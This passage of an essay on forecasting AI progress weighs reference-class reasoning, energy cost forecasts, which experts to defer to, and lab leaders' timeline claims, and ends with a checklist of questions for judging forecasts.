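In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) studied a different mistake. People who take the "inside view" forecast a project from its own plan and ignore how similar projects turned out, which makes them too optimistic. Kahneman had done this himself while working on a school curriculum. According to Margin Notes, the team expected to finish in two years. Kahneman then asked its curriculum expert about comparable teams, and he said that 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The project took eight years, and nobody ever used the curriculum. The expert had known the figures but hadn't thought to apply them to his own team.

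Kahneman and Lovallo's work concerned people who were planning something themselves, so it applies easily to people forecasting their own products, such as the executives who promised driverless cars. It could plausibly extend to people who doubt that someone else's AI will work, but it applies to them less clearly. A doctor who imagines everything a machine would have to learn is also reasoning from the details of one case, but those details make success look further away.

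The usual remedy is to look at similar cases, but AI offers several sets of them. Sarma and colleagues say that leading AI benchmarks often stop being useful within two years because models score too well on them. Driverless cars have taken far longer to develop. Work on patient notes resembles a benchmark because it is mostly text, but it also resembles driving because a rare error can hurt someone. The choice of comparison changes the forecast by a decade or more, and the research doesn't show which one to use.

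*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares forecasts from experts and from simple models with the actual 2019 costs of six energy technologies. Some models used Moore's law, in which costs fall by a steady percentage each year, and others used Wright's law, in which costs fall by a steady percentage each time total production doubles. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' middle forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies.

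Both methods were too pessimistic. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports that the middle forecasts were higher than the real cost for five of the six technologies. The researchers warned against generalizing because they had compared only a few related technologies, over ten years at most. Expert forecasts can also become outdated quickly, as they did for wind power. Beiter, Wiser and colleagues found in *Expert Elicitation Survey Predicts 37% to 49% Declines in Wind Energy Costs* that experts surveyed in 2020 expected future costs about 50% lower than experts had predicted only five years earlier.

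For AI, the comparison is most useful where a similar trend exists, such as in the computing power used in training or the length of software tasks that models can complete. It suggests starting from the trend, asking experts for specific reasons to depart from it, and widening their ranges, since experts' ranges for future energy costs were generally narrower than those of the forecasting models. But nobody has 30 years of data on how close AI is to being able to do a doctor's job. When a technology is new, experts may be the only source of forecasts. That was largely the situation in 2016, when there were no general language models yet and so no trend in their abilities to extend.

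### Whom should people defer to?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for listening to people who work with AI in practice. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that the invention of AI methods, the development of products and the adoption of those products move at different speeds, and they expect large effects on the economy to take decades. In slides for a talk of the same title, Narayanan says that domain experts know "a lot more than AI experts" about AI's power and limits in their own work. His examples include Hinton's forecast about radiologists and the bar exam, which AI can pass although lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. He also cites figures in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

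This is a strong argument about deployment and about what fails today. It doesn't give the same experts much authority on future capabilities, but Narayanan and Kapoor's position doesn't depend on that authority. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say that technical progress is more predictable than its social effects. They mention a 2021 essay by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo about what the world would look like in 2026. His technical predictions were "eerily accurate", they write, but his social predictions were mostly in the wrong direction.

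Narayanan argues that AI has already learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, so slow adoption will also slow down new capabilities. If he's right, people who know why hospitals adopt software slowly also know something about how fast medical AI will improve. The argument fits self-driving cars well, since their developers needed years on real roads, but it fits mathematics badly because a computer can check a proof whether or not anyone has adopted the AI that wrote it. Narayanan would probably answer that most tasks aren't like chess, and that medical research, for example, is limited by missing knowledge rather than computing power. How far that holds for ordinary office work is still open, and it is probably the most important disagreement here.

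Even people who expect fast progress can accept that adoption takes time. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives a 25% chance that AGI will take less than three years to spread through society, and a 50% chance that it will take less than ten.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Timelines* in 2021 that no job or credential makes someone an expert on when AI will transform the world, because the question draws on neuroscience, economics, history and probability as well as computer science. He wrote that relying only on AI researchers would be like relying on solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. Grace and colleagues likewise note that the people they survey are experts in AI research but may lack both forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors. They still consider researchers' predictions an important piece of evidence.

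Karnofsky considered the argument that people should wait until a mature field of AI forecasting reaches a consensus. He had some sympathy with this and agreed that the discussion was small and insular. But a consensus could take decades to form, and he thought that ignoring an idea until then would guarantee noticing it late. This is a persuasive argument for preparing, but it isn't evidence for any particular date. Karnofsky's foundation had also already committed money to the view that AI mattered enormously.

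Professional forecasters don't settle the question either. Superforecasters did worse than domain experts on the AI questions in the 2022 tournament. Their reputation also comes partly from how organizers combined their answers. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of the evidence, originally credited superforecasters in one passage, but was later changed to credit the best aggregation method of the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's forecasting team.

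So it makes sense to defer to different people about different parts of a claim. The doctor should have the most say about the notes, and the doctor and an engineer together should have the most say about the cause. An estimate of the date should start from the trend, and anyone who departs from it should give a reason that others can check.

### Early dates from the labs

In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. A month later, according to Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he said that something like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly exist by 2030. Because these statements include dates and some indication of confidence, they are better forecasts than most of the sceptical remarks of 2016.

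Lab leaders are excellent sources on what the newest models can do, including unreleased ones, and good sources on why those models fail. They have as little feedback as anyone else on their predictions of how long the failures will last, and their need to finance a company may bias those predictions. Amodei's forecast of a billion-dollar training run in 2024 seems to have been too early.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that lab leaders say "within five years" in 95% of the cases where a capability arrives and 80% of the cases where it doesn't. By the same Bayesian calculation as before, one such statement raises a 30% probability of arrival only to 34%. A lab leader who said "not within five years" would lower the same 30% to about 10%, because lab leaders so rarely say that. Several leaders agreeing adds little if they are all looking at the same trends and raising money from the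 same investors.

None of this shows that Amodei is wrong. By December 2026, AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but the leading models still fell short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its own staff. His threshold of "almost all things" therefore looks unmet so far, with a year of his main window left. Forethought contrasts his dates with those of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, whose median estimate for fully automating remote work was 2045. Part of the gap arises because automating every remote job is a very demanding standard. But both men know computing trends very well, so people who are familiar with the technology can evidently still disagree about the date.

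### Questions to ask

- **Which system did the speaker try, and when?** Ng's doubts about AI answering a refund email were reasonable in early 2019 and out of date within four years.
- **Does "can't" refer to the capability or the product?** Facebook's engineers rejected free-form photo captions because they weren't accurate enough to ship, although researchers could already produce them.
- **Who could remove the obstacle, and what would they gain?** Pesenti judged what companies could afford in 2019, before ChatGPT gave them a reason to spend much more.
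- **What would prove the claim wrong, and by what date?** Brooks's prediction about driverless taxis in 50 cities has an answer due in 2028. The AAAI respondents' doubts about "current AI approaches" may never get one.
- **Does the forecast depart from a measured trend, and why?** The wind experts of 2015 expected costs to fall much more slowly than they did.
- **How many separate opinions are there?** Brooks sat on the AI100 panel that found no general-purpose AI in 2016, so his view and the panel's don't count as two.
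- **Would the speaker have said the same thing anyway?** Car companies had investors to impress in 2016, whether or not driverless cars were close.
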